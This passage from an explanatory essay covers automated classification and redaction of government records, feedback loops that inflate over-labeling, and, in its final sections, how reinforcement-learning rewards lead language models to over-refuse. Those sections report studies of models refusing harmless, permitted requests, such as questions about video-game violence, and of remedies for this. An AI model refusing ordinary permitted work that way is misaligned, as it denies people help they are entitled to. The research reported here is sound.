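Declassification software like this decides about whole cables, but FOIA requires finer decisions, often sentence by sentence. Researchers have concentrated on the fifth exemption's deliberative process privilege, which protects frank advice between officials. To qualify, material has to come before the agency's decision and contain someone's opinion or recommendation. A memo can mix protected advice with facts that the agency has to release, sometimes in the same paragraph.

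Baron, Mahmoud Sayed and Douglas Oard tested several methods on papers from the Clinton White House, in a study they posted in 2020 and published in 2022. Larooij and Graus (2026) report in *To Redact, or not to Redact?* that the best method was a classifier that marked where a privileged passage began and continued. The results varied when the researchers trained a model on one official's papers or one reviewer's labels and tested it on another's. In 2023 Baron told the advisory committee that methods like these were about 70% accurate, a figure that doesn't separate missed advice from needless redaction.

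Karl Branting and colleagues, including Baron, then relabeled the papers sentence by sentence. They marked a sentence as deliberative only if it would be deliberative in any context, such as a suggestion that the president could announce a new child-care corps. They trained several classifiers on the sentences. The best overall was BERT, a language model that developers usually train further for a particular task.

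Larooij and Graus tested two newer language models, without further training, on 4,502 of these sentences, about 29% of which were deliberative. One model was Qwen3.5 9B, which is small enough to run on an agency's own computers, so unreleased records stay on site. The other was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap commercial model from Google. The error counts in the table are approximate and are calculated from the published rates.

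| Method | Precision | Recall | Deliberative sentences missed | Other sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on the task | 73% | 71% | 374 | 339 |
| Qwen, simple question | 71% | 46% | 700 | 244 |
| Qwen, reasoning steps and examples | 54% | 80% | 258 | 873 |
| Gemini, simple question | 55% | 81% | 248 | 840 |

When the researchers asked Qwen only whether a sentence was deliberative, it missed far more sentences than it wrongly flagged. They next told it to check first whether a decision was still pending and then whether the sentence gave an opinion, and showed it five examples that had previously been difficult for it. With these additions, it found about 440 more deliberative sentences but also wrongly flagged about 630 more that were not deliberative. The change would benefit an agency that considers a missed sentence more than about 1.4 times as bad as a needless redaction.

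Replacing BERT with the improved Qwen is a much worse trade. Qwen would catch about 116 more deliberative sentences but wrongly flag about 534 more of the others, so the switch makes sense only if missing a deliberative sentence is at least 4.6 times as bad as wrongly flagging another one. Larooij and Graus chose the F2 score, which gives recall more weight than precision, as a main measure, and Qwen scores higher on it (0.731 to BERT's 0.714). BERT scores higher on F1, which weighs the two equally (0.720 to Qwen's 0.646).

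They justify the choice by arguing that failing to redact something sensitive can do much more harm than suggesting too many redactions. That is convincing for an informant's name but less so for a decades-old suggestion about a child-care program. Agencies may withhold advice only if they reasonably foresee harm from releasing it, and the test did not consider whether they would. Flagging a sentence can therefore count as correct in the test even when the law would require the sentence's release.

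Qwen did better than BERT on the most difficult group of documents, finding 75% of the deliberative sentences compared with BERT's 57%, with roughly the same precision. BERT may also have had an unfair advantage overall, because its training data could include other sentences from the test documents. A trained model may do worse on a new official's papers because it depends on old ones, which an untrained model does not.

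Small changes in how the models were used could determine whether they flagged too much or too little. In one version, a second copy of Qwen reviewed the first copy's answer and a third settled disagreements. Precision rose to 77%, but recall fell to 40%. In another setup, the second copy criticized the first one's step-by-step reasoning and the third acted as judge. When the judge sided with the critic, it removed 611 incorrect flags but also 476 correct ones. Adding examples to Gemini's simple question lowered its recall from 81% to 65%. As in Hu's tests of harmful content, an agency can't assume a language model will be cautious or lax without testing the exact setup the agency will use.

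Precision could also be much lower in ordinary use. Like the earlier researchers, Larooij and Graus left out a group of documents in which only 8% of the sentences were deliberative. If the improved Qwen made errors at the same rates on those documents, only about 20% of its flags would be correct, instead of 54%. Neither model is close to the strongest available in late 2026, so these results don't show the limit of what software can do. With a stronger model, someone would still have to decide how much worse a missed sentence is than a needless redaction.

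### Systems entering use in 2026

Agencies are now adopting AI for decisions where the published tests offer much less guidance. In October 2026 the Pentagon ordered a pilot of ACME, the Air Force system behind the classification project that Lawrence described. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published any error rates for ACME, for either missed secrets or over-labeling.

The State Department's results can't fill that gap. Its model reviews cables after 25 years, when reviewers release more than 96% of them, and people have already made release decisions on hundreds of thousands of similar cables. ACME is meant to help with new information, whose sensitivity depends on current operations. If the Pentagon measures success by agreement with existing classification guides, a system that over-classifies because a guide is too strict will look accurate.

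Software that applied the same guidance everywhere could prevent some of the incorrect labels that the Pentagon complains about, especially where two offices mark the same fact differently. But if one office marks a fact Secret and another leaves it unclassified, the software could apply either label to both, so consistency could make labels more restrictive or less.

Civilian agencies are also using AI to process FOIA requests. *Trump Admin Is Reportedly Giving FOIA Requests an AI Makeover* (Yildirim, 2026) describes a *Washington Post* investigation that found the government would expand its use of AI to automate redactions. Customs and Border Protection was acquiring a Google tool, the Interior Department was using tools from Microsoft, and the Justice Department was using tools from Veritone. In *HHS tests AI in FOIA processing, launches ‘radical transparency’ website*, Robles (2026)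 reported on November 30 that the Department of Health and Human Services is also testing AI for FOIA requests.

None of these agencies appears to have published error rates for its redaction tools. Among the tests described here, only the State Department's 1997 counts give detailed results from an agency's own system, and that system doesn't redact anything. Stein said in 2023 that redaction software worked well for email addresses, names and some other private data, but was not ready for exemptions that required judgment. He singled out the fifth exemption and acknowledged the public's fear that a model would apply it to everything, so that "nothing will ever come out again." Language models have improved greatly since then, but in the 2026 privilege test, the kind of model an agency could run itself still produced many needless flags.

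The workload gives supporters of automation a strong argument. Between fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2025, the number of full-time FOIA staff at 25 departments and agencies fell by 16% and their backlogs grew by 27%, according to OGIS's *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). OGIS found that the Education Department lost 54% of its FOIA staff and the Treasury lost 39%. Requesters can use automation too. The State Department received 500 requests from one person within a few minutes.

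Old records are even harder to review by hand because there are so many. State Department reviewers can process at most about eight million pages a year, or a little over one terabyte. The Obama presidential library holds 250 terabytes of digital records. If the department had to review all of them, it would take about 200 years. The public can't see records that haven't been reviewed, so software that wrongly withholds some pages could still release far more than the current process does.

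Critics worry that the tools will lead agencies to withhold more. Dent (2026) raises this possibility in *The US government plans to use AI to help redact documents*. The evidence for it depends on what the software does and who checks it. The State Department's model withheld very few harmless cables, and people reread every cable it withheld. In the privilege test, the version of Qwen with the highest recall flagged about 27% of the sentences that were not deliberative. If staff accepted those flags without reading them, requesters would lose those sentences even though the privilege didn't cover them.

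The improved Qwen flagged 42% of the sentences, while the State Department's model withheld about 1% of the cables, so checking Qwen's flags would take far more work. An agency that has lost a third of its FOIA staff may not have enough people to reread that much text, even if a person officially approves each redaction.

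## Why can over-labeling grow after a system is deployed?

If an agency's staff don't reread the documents its software restricts, the agency is unlikely to find out which restrictions were wrong. Missed secrets are easier to notice, because anyone can read a released document and may recognize the secret and report it. People rarely complain about a harmless document that stays closed, because they can't read it and may not know it exists. Developers therefore hear about missed secrets far more often than about needless restrictions. If they correct the software using only this one-sided feedback, over-labeling can grow without anyone deciding to be more cautious.

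### The errors a developer hears about

In the earlier example of 10,000 documents and a cost ratio of 49 to 1, the system labels 2,000 documents, 1,625 of them wrongly, and misses 40 secrets. Suppose the developer learns of half of the misses and 1% of the over-labels, which is 20 missed secrets and about 16 over-labels. The two errors then look about equally common, although there are about 41 over-labels for each miss.

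The reported costs are even more misleading. The actual cost is 1,960 for the 40 misses and 1,625 for the over-labels, but the reported cost is 980 for the misses and only 16 for the over-labels. Because a miss is 50 times as likely to be reported, a developer who minimizes the reported cost in effect treats a miss as 2,450 times as costly as an over-label. The matching threshold is about 0.0004, so the system would label all 10,000 documents. The reported cost would fall from 996 to 96, while the actual cost would rise from 3,585 to 9,585.

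These reporting rates are made up. The 1% rate for over-labels is probably too high for the federal government, where Goitein and Shapiro roughly calculated that colleagues challenged one in ten thousand wrong decisions. Nobody seems to have measured how many missed secrets come to light, and half could be far too high, since a secret can sit in a public archive for years before anyone recognizes it. The distortion depends only on the ratio of the two rates.

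### Retraining on the reports

A developer can cause the same drift just by adding corrected documents to the training data. Suppose the original training set has the same makeup as the example, and the system handles a new batch of 10,000 similar documents each round. After each round, the developer adds the reported errors with their correct labels and retrains. Suppose the classifier can't distinguish documents within a group, so it gives each one the same score, which is the fraction of that group's training documents that are sensitive.

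The bottom group starts with 40 sensitive documents out of 8,000. All 20 reported secrets come from this group, because the system leaves nothing else open. After one round the group has 60 out of 8,020, and its score keeps rising:

| Rounds of retraining | Score of bottom group | Score of middle group | Labeled | Wrongly labeled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.005 | 0.050 | 2,000 | 1,625 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.049 | 2,000 | 1,625 |
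| 6 | 0.0197 | 0.047 | 2,000 | 1,625 |
| 7 | 0.022 | 0.047 | 10,000 | 9,585 |

After seven rounds, the bottom group passes the threshold of 0.02 and the system labels everything. With real scores, the growth would be more gradual. Every correction in this example is accurate, but over-labeling still grows because nobody reports correct decisions, so the developer never adds the 7,960 harmless documents that the system correctly leaves open each round.

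Reports of over-labeling push the system toward labeling less, but their effect is too small. The middle group produces only about 14 of these reports a round, so it would take 158 rounds to bring that group below the threshold. Once the system labels everything, reports about the bottom group rise to about 80 a round and no new misses occur. After 11 rounds, these reports would lead the system to stop labeling the bottom group, but a single round of newly reported secrets would then make it label the group again for about another dozen rounds.

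Some developers might instead add the whole batch to the training data with the system's own labels, correcting only those reported as wrong. The bottom group's score would fall, because the 20 unreported secrets would count as harmless. But the middle group's score would rise from 0.05 to 0.52 after one round, because 1,486 of its 1,500 new documents would count as sensitive. Over-labeling wouldn't grow in this simplified case, but it would become harder to find. If the agency later hired people to review documents scoring between 0.01 and 0.5, they would see none of these 1,500.

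*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) analyzes a similar procedure, in which each round adds some examples labeled by people and some labeled by the previous model. Retraining made classifiers more accurate but also more biased. This is a reason not to take rising accuracy as proof that a labeling system isn't drifting, although the paper didn't study secrecy.

The State Department's cable model is largely protected from this drift, because people read every cable it withholds.

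### Apples, bail and bank loans

*Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 1992) describes a learner that accepts or rejects a series of items and finds out the right answer only for those it accepts, like someone who can tell whether an apple is rotten only by biting it. Similarly, a system that labels documents finds out whether a document contains a secret only if the document is released, so it doesn't learn which of the documents it withheld were over-labeled.

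Their main result, which they developed further in *Apple tasting* (2000), is a way to convert an ordinary learning method, which gets the right answer every time, into one that works with one-sided feedback. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, state the guarantee. If the ordinary method would wrongly accept at most M₊ items and wrongly reject at most M₋ out of T, the converted method makes on average at most

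M₊ + 2√(T × M₋)

mistakes. Suppose an ordinary method would release at most five secrets and over-label at most four documents out of 10,000. With one-sided feedback, the limit rises from nine mistakes to 405. Only the over-labels are multiplied by something that grows with the archive, because those are the mistakes the learner can't observe. The limit still grows more slowly than the archive: for a million documents it would be 4,005, or 0.4% instead of 4%.

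The converted method has to accept some items it predicts are bad. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) explains that STAP, one of the original algorithms, picks these items at random. A learner that never accepts items it predicts are bad can keep rejecting the same good items forever.

An example from Raman and colleagues, adapted here to documents, shows why excessive caution is harder to unlearn than excessive openness. Suppose exactly one kind of document is sensitive. A system can release everything until it makes one mistake, which shows it which kind to withhold. But if exactly one kind is harmless, the system may have to try releasing many kinds before it finds that one, and each wrong guess releases a secret.

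The original guarantee assumes that some rule the learner could find fits every label perfectly, which is unrealistic for secrecy. Raman and colleagues extended the theory to inconsistent labels. With such labels, the number of mistakes the learner makes beyond those of the best available rule grows roughly with the square root of the number of items, as long as the set of possible rules isn't too complex. In 2025, *Deterministic Apple Tasting* showed that the learner doesn't need random choices when a perfect rule exists, although it can make a few more mistakes without them.

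In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026) let the learner choose which item to judge next, which is closer to how an agency works through a backlog. Depending on the possible rules, mistakes stay constant, grow at most logarithmically, grow roughly with the square root of the number of items, or grow in proportion to it. With inconsistent labels, only the last two growth rates are possible.

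Evaluating a system is also harder when some outcomes stay hidden. A judge who jails a defendant never learns whether that person would have returned to court. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) addresses this with a method called contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. It starts with the defendants released by the most lenient judges, because their outcomes are known. The system being evaluated picks which of these defendants to jail until the share it releases is as small as a stricter judge's. Researchers then compare the rate of failure to appear among the remaining defendants with the rate among those the stricter judge released.

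Contraction can test software that is stricter than the most lenient judge, but not software that would release people whom every judge jailed. This is a serious gap for documents, because measuring over-labeling requires finding out whether documents that everyone restricts are harmless.

Recent work has not removed the difficulty. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the core problem as evaluating a new system with data collected under the existing system it is meant to improve. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) considers judges who know things that are not in the records. In that case, the data generally give only a range for performance. An exact figure requires assuming that the recorded facts account for which outcomes are missing, and that every kind of case had some chance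 of release.

Lenders have a similar problem, because they learn whether a customer repays only if they grant the loan. Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem* that a model can learn from its wrong approvals, because the defaults enter its training data. Wrong rejections produce no repayment data, so the model can keep turning down a type of applicant who would have repaid.

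Their remedy, PLOT, takes some applicants the model would reject, temporarily adds them to the training data as if they had repaid, and retrains the model. If the new model predicts repayment, the lender grants the loan. Many similar past defaults would outweigh the made-up example, so PLOT mainly accepts these extra applicants when there are few such defaults in the data. In tests on data about incomes, bank marketing and handwritten digits, PLOT matched or beat the alternatives. It was three to five times as likely to accept an item the current model wrongly rejected as one the model correctly rejected. Pacchiano and colleagues also proved that PLOT's total losses relative to perfect decisions grow only logarithmically, provided good and bad cases are clearly separated.

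But a bad loan in that study costs only as much as a good loan earns. If an archive released doubtful documents to see what happened, each wrong release would do 49 times as much harm as a correct one did good. Unlike judges and lenders, though, an archive can check its decisions without that risk, because someone with a clearance can read a restricted document and judge it without releasing it.

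### Labels inherited from other documents

Over-labeling can also grow without retraining. When Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, creates a document from several labeled files, it applies the highest-priority label among them. In Microsoft's example, a proposal based on a "Highly Confidential" financial analysis and a "Confidential" brief on competitors becomes "Highly Confidential".

An inherited label replaces a lower one even if a person chose the lower one, which Microsoft notes is different from its other automatic labeling. Inheritance never lowers a label, so a label that is too high stays that way unless someone changes it.

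This rule makes sense because software can't easily tell which source a sentence came from, and if a summary took its sources' lowest label, anyone could remove a restriction by asking for a summary. But the rule ignores how much of each source ends up in the new document. A proposal that takes only the company's address from the financial analysis would still be labeled "Highly Confidential".

Suppose a new document draws on five documents chosen at random from the 10,000, 20% of which have the restrictive label. There is a 67% chance that at least one of the five has the label and the new document inherits it. In about 50% of all cases, the new document inherits the label only from sources that shouldn't have had it. If people then write documents that each draw on five of these new ones, 99.6% of that next set will have the label. Real sources aren't random, and sensitive documents probably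 tend to draw on each other, so the labeled share would grow more slowly than this, but it would still grow.

Microsoft has been extending inheritance to more products. According to a Microsoft update from July 2025, an agent (an assistant that users can build for a particular task) takes the highest label among its knowledge sources. Microsoft's *Sensitivity label inheritance for Teams meeting artifacts* (2026) announced inheritance for meeting transcripts, recordings and notes, but administrators have to turn it on. Microsoft's *Automatically apply email sensitivity labels from labeled attachments* (2026) announced that Outlook's phone apps would apply or recommend labels for emails based on their attachments, without administrators having to do anything.

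Inheritance also has gaps that can leave sensitive text without a label. For example, a file doesn't inherit the label of the SharePoint site that holds it. Microsoft's documentation sets out the rules but gives no figures on how often an inherited label is too high.

### Reviewers who accept the suggested label

Human review may not interrupt this growth if reviewers see the software's suggestion first. In *How the Accuracy and Confidence of Sensitivity Classification Affects Digital Sensitivity Review* (McDonald, Macdonald and Ounis, 2020), people reviewed real government documents with no suggestions, with suggestions from a simulated classifier that had 70% balanced accuracy, or with perfect suggestions. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the share of sensitive documents the classifier gets right and the share of harmless documents it gets right.

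Suggestions from the imperfect classifier raised the reviewers' own balanced accuracy by 38% and helped them work 72% faster. With the perfect classifier, their balanced accuracy rose by 60% and they worked 62% faster. Since balanced accuracy can't exceed 100%, a 60% increase means that the unaided reviewers scored at most 62.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. An agency that hid all suggestions to keep its reviewers independent could end up with much worse labels.

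The speed results are less reassuring. Suggestions made reviewers 38% faster when they and the classifier both judged a document sensitive, but no faster when they disagreed with the classifier. Reviewers under pressure to finish a queue therefore have a reason to agree. The comparison involved only about eight people, and it doesn't show how often they accepted a wrong suggestion to restrict a document.

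Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested deference more directly, though not on secrets. They hired 410 people to tag quotes from community conversations with themes such as vaccine hesitancy, and showed some of them tags suggested by a language model. Those people often took the suggestions, which significantly changed the overall mix of tags. They were no faster than people without suggestions, but they felt more confident. Both groups failed simple comprehension checks about equally often, so inattention alone doesn't explain the deference.

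When Schroeder and colleagues then scored the models against the tags that people had chosen with the models' help, measured performance rose significantly. An agency that judges its software by how often reviewers agree with it could make the same mistake. Experienced reviewers might defer less than the taggers, who had no special training and were choosing among several plausible answers, though reviewers also face more than one plausible answer when a secret is borderline.

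The reviewers' decisions then become training data, and McDonald and colleagues warned in 2019 that a classifier could pick up reviewers' unconscious biases this way. Suppose reviewers read the 1,500 documents in the middle group, which the software suggests restricting, and accept 30% of the wrong suggestions. They would restrict about 428 harmless documents along with the 75 sensitive ones. A classifier trained on those decisions would score the group at about 0.34 instead of 0.05. If they accepted more than about 47%, the score would pass 0.5, and the software would label the whole group without human review.

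Below that level, the score would rise once and then stay constant, unless reviewers deferred more to higher scores. In the 2020 experiment, reviewers did not agree with the classifier significantly more often when it was more confident, which is some evidence against a runaway effect. Deference can also cause the opposite error, when a reviewer trusts a wrong "not sensitive" suggestion and releases a secret.

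Trust in a model can also delay the discovery that it has become inaccurate. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) simulated doctors who treated nearly every patient with a predicted risk above 50%, which hid whether those patients would have fallen ill without treatment. This greatly delayed detection when the model's errors grew mainly among high-risk patients, but made little difference when the change was symmetric. The first case seems closer to over-labeling, because over-labeled documents are by definition among those the system restricts.

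### Random audits

No published study appears to have tracked how over-labeling changes in a deployed system over several rounds of retraining. The experiment with government documents shows that suggestions affect sensitivity reviewers, and the number of formal challenges to classification is known to be tiny. The conclusion that over-labeling grows as a result is inferred from theory and from other fields. A random audit would show whether it happens in a particular system.

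Suppose reviewers read a random 200 of the 2,000 labeled documents. They should find about 162 that don't need the label. Because they read one document in ten, they would multiply by ten and estimate 1,620 over-labels, far more than the 16 that were reported. The margin of error is about five percentage points, which gives a range from roughly 1,520 to 1,720.

If each review counts as a loss of 0.5, as before, the audit adds a loss of 100. Releasing the 162 harmless documents avoids a loss of 162, which more than offsets this. Releasing all 200 to test their labels, as in apple tasting, would expose about 38 secrets, for a loss of more than 1,800. The margin of error depends mainly on how many documents people read, so a sample of 200 would be almost as informative for an archive with two million labeled documents.

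An agency may want to read a larger share of the doubtful documents, and it can correct for that afterwards. Suppose it reads 180 of the 1,500 documents in the middle group and 20 of the 500 in the top group. Reviewers would find about 171 over-labels in the middle group and 8 in the top group. Pooling the samples would give an estimate of 1,790 over-labels among the 2,000 documents, which is too high. Weighting each document by the number it represents, 8.3 in the middle group and 25 in the top group, gives 1,425 + 200, or 1,625. An agency could also sample each subject separately, much as *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* used a separate apple-tasting scheme for each type of action.

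This correction works only if every document has some chance of being selected. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this assumption is rarely reasonable when human decisions determine which outcomes are seen, because cases that people always restrict never enter the data. An audit can include those cases, but not files the auditors aren't allowed to open. Complaints and appeals also miss some documents, because people can't contest the label on a document they don't know exists.

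Missed secrets are much more expensive to find by random audit. A random sample of 200 of the 8,000 open documents would contain one missed secret on average, and would have a 37% chance of containing none. So the agency still needs reports of missed secrets. It can correct those documents and look for new kinds of secret among them, but it shouldn't add them to the training data as if they were typical. It could retrain without the drift by reading a random tenth of the whole batch, including open documents, at a cost of 500 a round.

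The auditors also have to make their judgments independently of the software. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on labeling text in several languages, showed people the model's answer only after they had recorded their own, and an expert then reviewed disagreements. In several cases, the model had found something people had overlooked, so comparing the answers afterwards can also catch missed secrets. An agency should also mix open documents into the sample, or the auditors will know that the software restricted everything they are reading.

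Hiding the label won't help if the auditors also over-label. If they wrongly uphold 30% of the unnecessary labels, they will find about 114 over-labels instead of 162, and the estimate will fall to about 1,140. So the agency would also need a second team, with different labeling habits, to reread part of the sample.

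## What happens when a language model is trained on an unequal reward?

Developers can use reinforcement learning to teach a chatbot when to refuse. The model tries out responses, a scoring program gives each one a reward, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The penalty for a dangerous answer sets how much worse it counts than a needless refusal. But the reward for refusing, and the way the model learns, can make the model refuse much more often than that difference justifies.

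### The arithmetic of refusing

Suppose a model earns 1 for answering a harmless request, loses K for answering a harmful one, and gets 0 for refusing. If p is the probability that a request is harmful, answering earns on average

(1 − p) − Kp = 1 − (1 + K)p.

Refusing is better when this is below zero, which means

p > 1 / (1 + K).

When K is 49, the threshold is 0.02, which matches the general rule for sensitivity labels at 49 to 1. This reward is appropriate if a dangerous answer really is 49 times as bad as a helpful one is good.

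Now suppose every refusal also earns a bonus r, perhaps because the people who rate the responses like a polite refusal. The model should then refuse when 1 − (1 + K)p is below r, or

p > (1 − r) / (1 + K).

A bonus of 0.5 halves the threshold to 0.01, and a bonus of 0.8 lowers it to 0.004. At 0.004, the model would refuse all 10,000 items in the earlier example, because even the safest group has a probability of 0.005. The threshold falls this far because refusing harmless requests earns the bonus too. If only refusals of harmful requests earned it, the threshold would hardly move.

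| Change to the reward, with K = 49 | Threshold for refusing |
|---|---|
| None | 0.020 |
| Bonus of 0.5 for every refusal | 0.010 |
| Bonus of 0.5 for refusing harmful requests only | 0.0198 |
| Penalty of 1 for refusing harmless requests | 0.039 |
| No reward for helpful answers | 0 |

In the last row, answering earns −Kp and refusing earns 0, so refusing is best at any risk above zero, whatever the size of K. A developer who cut K from 49 to 2 would still get a model that refuses everything.

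Real reward schemes can be much less unequal than 49 to 1. In *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026), a safe response to a harmful request earns 1.5 and an unsafe one earns 0. For a request that only sounds sensitive, a safe answer earns 0.5 for safety and 1 for complying, while a refusal earns only the 0.5 for safety. Answering a harmful request unsafely therefore loses 1.5, and refusing a harmless one loses 1, a ratio of 1.5 to 1. If a model can't tell which kind of request it has, refusing is better only when p, the probability that the request is harmful, is above 0.4.

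The mix of training requests can undo that mildness. Suppose half of the training requests are harmful, but only 1% of real users' requests are. A request that is as likely as not to be harmful in training then has odds of only about 1 to 99 of being harmful in use. Balancing the data inflated the medical models' scores for the same reason. Unless the developer corrects for the mix, a reward that treats both errors equally would produce a model that acts in use as if missing a harmful request were 99 times as bad as flagging a harmless one.

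### What learning adds

The algebra gives a fixed threshold, but models in training don't always settle on one. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a reward for models that handle images and text, with a penalty for refusing harmless requests. When the penalty had about the same weight as safety, the model swung between over-refusal and unsafe answers. Training worked only when safety had much more weight than the penalty.

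A model also has to try a response before it can learn that the response scores well. In one common method, the model writes several responses to the same request, and training reinforces the ones that score above the group's average. If all of them are refusals with the same score, the model learns nothing from that request. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) used groups of eight. If a model answers a harmless request half the time, only 0.4% of groups that size will contain no answer. If it answers 10% of the time, 43% will contain none, and if it answers 1% of the time, 92% will contain none. A model that has almost stopped answering therefore gets very little evidence that answering would score higher, much like a learner in the apple-tasting problem that never tastes an apple.

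*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) found the opposite of over-refusal in models that kept working on problems they couldn't solve. The models had no refusals to learn from because they never refused, and a better reward alone would have needed a prohibitive number of attempts. The remedy was to pair each failed attempt with a version that ended in a refusal, which earned 0 instead of −1. For a model that refuses too often, a developer could do the reverse and add examples of good answers to harmless requests.

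Refusal also spreads from one type of request to another, because training changes weights that the model uses for all of them. A question about how to kill a video game character shares much of its vocabulary with a question about how to murder someone. If most training examples with the word "kill" end in a refusal, the model can learn to refuse requests because they contain that word. Developers therefore mix harmless requests into safety training. Kim and Kumar did this to keep their model from collapsing into strict refusals, and *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) deliberately included ambiguous requests.

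Over-caution can appear as shorter answers as well as refusals. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) trained two small models on a safety reward, and their answers to ordinary instructions became 36% to 60% shorter, depending on the model and the run. When a reward for helpfulness was added, they were about 30% shorter. A shorter answer isn't necessarily worse, but a test that counts only refusals wouldn't detect the change.

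### Measuring over-refusal

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described this problem before these experiments. In 2022 it reported that an assistant trained on people's ratings was often evasive. The raters had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and after giving one, the assistant could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. Anthropic's next method trained the assistant to explain its objections instead.

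Researchers then built test sets of harmless requests that sound harmful. XSTest (2023) is small and handwritten, and also includes harmful requests for comparison. OR-Bench (2024) has about 80,000 automatically generated requests, with a harder subset of about 1,000.

A model's refusal rate on harmless requests depends heavily on the test. Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Please refuse to answer me!*, found that Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, refused 5% of the harmless requests in XSTest, 25% in a third test called OKTest, and 67% in OR-Bench. These rates are useful for comparing two versions of a model on the same requests, but they don't measure how often a model would refuse ordinary requests, because the tests leave out the recipes and spreadsheets that make up so much of real use.

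### Can the model tell the requests apart?

If a model can't distinguish a harmless request from a harmful one, a developer can reduce over-refusal only by accepting more dangerous answers. But if the model represents the difference and fails to use it, better training could reduce both errors. Recent experiments have produced conflicting evidence about which is the case.

In *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to separate 100 malicious requests from 100 ordinary harmless ones using the internal activations of three small models as they read each request. The probes did this well. But when given 100 harmless requests from OR-Bench that models tend to refuse, they classified most as malicious. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models can't effectively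 distinguish these harmless requests from malicious ones.

In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) plotted how Llama 2 7B represents harmful, ordinary and over-refused requests in each of its 32 layers. The over-refused requests were visibly separate from the harmful ones at layer 13, but the two groups increasingly overlapped in later layers.

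These results may conflict less than the conclusions do. Zhang and colleagues trained their probes without any over-refused requests. The probes could have learned to detect alarming words, which are enough to separate malicious requests from recipes, and so failed on harmless requests containing the same words. Another probe might have found a difference that these missed. Chen and colleagues relied on two-dimensional plots, which can hide differences in other dimensions, so the overlap in the later layers could also be misleading. They also used a different model. A fairer test would be to train a probe at every layer on both harmful and over-refused requests, then test it on new examples of each.

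Chen and colleagues also offer an explanation of how refusal spreads. A gradient is the direction in which training changes a model's weights. Refusals tend to repeat the same few phrases, so the gradients from harmful requests are alike and add up. Let m be the log-probability that the model refuses a particular harmless request, minus the log-probability that it gives a helpful answer. One small training step on harmful requests changes m by about

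η × (g_refuse − g_answer) · g_harm.

Here η is the step size, g_harm is the average gradient from the harmful requests, and the other two gradients are for refusing and for answering the harmless request. The dot product measures how well two gradients line up. In Llama 2 7B, g_harm lined up better with refusing than with answering, so teaching the model to refuse harmful requests also tended to make it refuse similar-sounding harmless ones. This can happen even when every training label is correct.

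Qi and colleagues say the failure occurs when the model chooses its words. When asked how to kill someone in the game *Call of Duty*, Qwen3 8B gave "I", the start of a refusal, a 61% probability as its first word. "Kill" and "Sure", which could begin an answer, had 0.87% and 0.41%. Qi and colleagues take this to mean that the model recognizes the alternative but fails to select it. Such small probabilities are weak evidence for that, since a language model gives almost every word some probability. They do illustrate the sampling problem, though, because about 90% of groups of eight responses would contain neither opening.

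Kim and Kumar blame the reasoning that some models write before they answer. They gave four models 1,000 harmful requests and found that the models rarely explored a dangerous interpretation in their reasoning. When the models did, their final answers tended to be dangerous too. Kim and Kumar call much of this reasoning a "rubber stamp" for a decision the model has already made. But the experiment used only harmful requests, so it doesn't directly test how the models reason about harmless ones.

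### What the remedies achieve

Each group based a remedy on its explanation. Chen and colleagues trained models on 200 harmful requests, 200 ordinary ones and 100 that were harmless but likely to be refused. Their method, GOAL, takes the updates for those 100 requests and removes the components that lie along the main directions of the harmful requests' gradients. It also trains the model to keep those 100 requests separate from the harmful ones in its last layer.

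| Harmless requests answered | Original model | Ordinary training on similar data | GOAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, hard OR-Bench | 26% | 66% | 77% |
| Llama 2 13B, hard OR-Bench | 20% | 59% | 73% |
| Gemma 7B, hard OR-Bench | 62% | 58% | 70% |
| Llama 2 7B, OKTest | 76% | 92% | 97% |

For the Llama models, ordinary training with correct examples gave more than 70% of the improvement, so a developer could try that first. It didn't work for Gemma, Google's small model, where it made the hard OR-Bench result slightly worse. Safety scores mostly held up, although Llama 2 7B fell from 99.8% to 98.6% on one collection of safety tests with GOAL. GOAL's success only weakly supports the explanation behind it, because the method leaves the harmful gradients unchanged and they still push the model toward refusal.

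Chen and colleagues kept those gradients at full strength because they feared that weakening them would make the model less safe. Zhang and colleagues weakened some of them by giving a harmful example less weight the more it resembles over-refused requests. They also trained the model to refuse after the start of a harmful answer instead of straight away. The table compares their method with two existing training methods, DPO and NPO, on Llama 3 8B.

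| Method | Attacks that succeed | Tricky harmless requests refused | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 13.7% | 40.3% | 27 | 14 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 8.6% | 25.4% | 17 | 9 |
| DPO | 5.2% | 55.9% | 31 | 6 |
| NPO | 2.6% | 89.8% | 46 | 4 |

The score is λ times the first error rate plus (1 − λ) times the second, so lower is better. Zhang and colleagues use a λ of 0.5 and recommend 0.7 to 0.9 for areas such as healthcare. At 0.5, their method scores best by a wide margin. The last column, calculated here from their error rates, puts 49 times as much weight on successful attacks as on refusals of harmless requests, and the method that refuses nine in ten of the harmless requests scores best.

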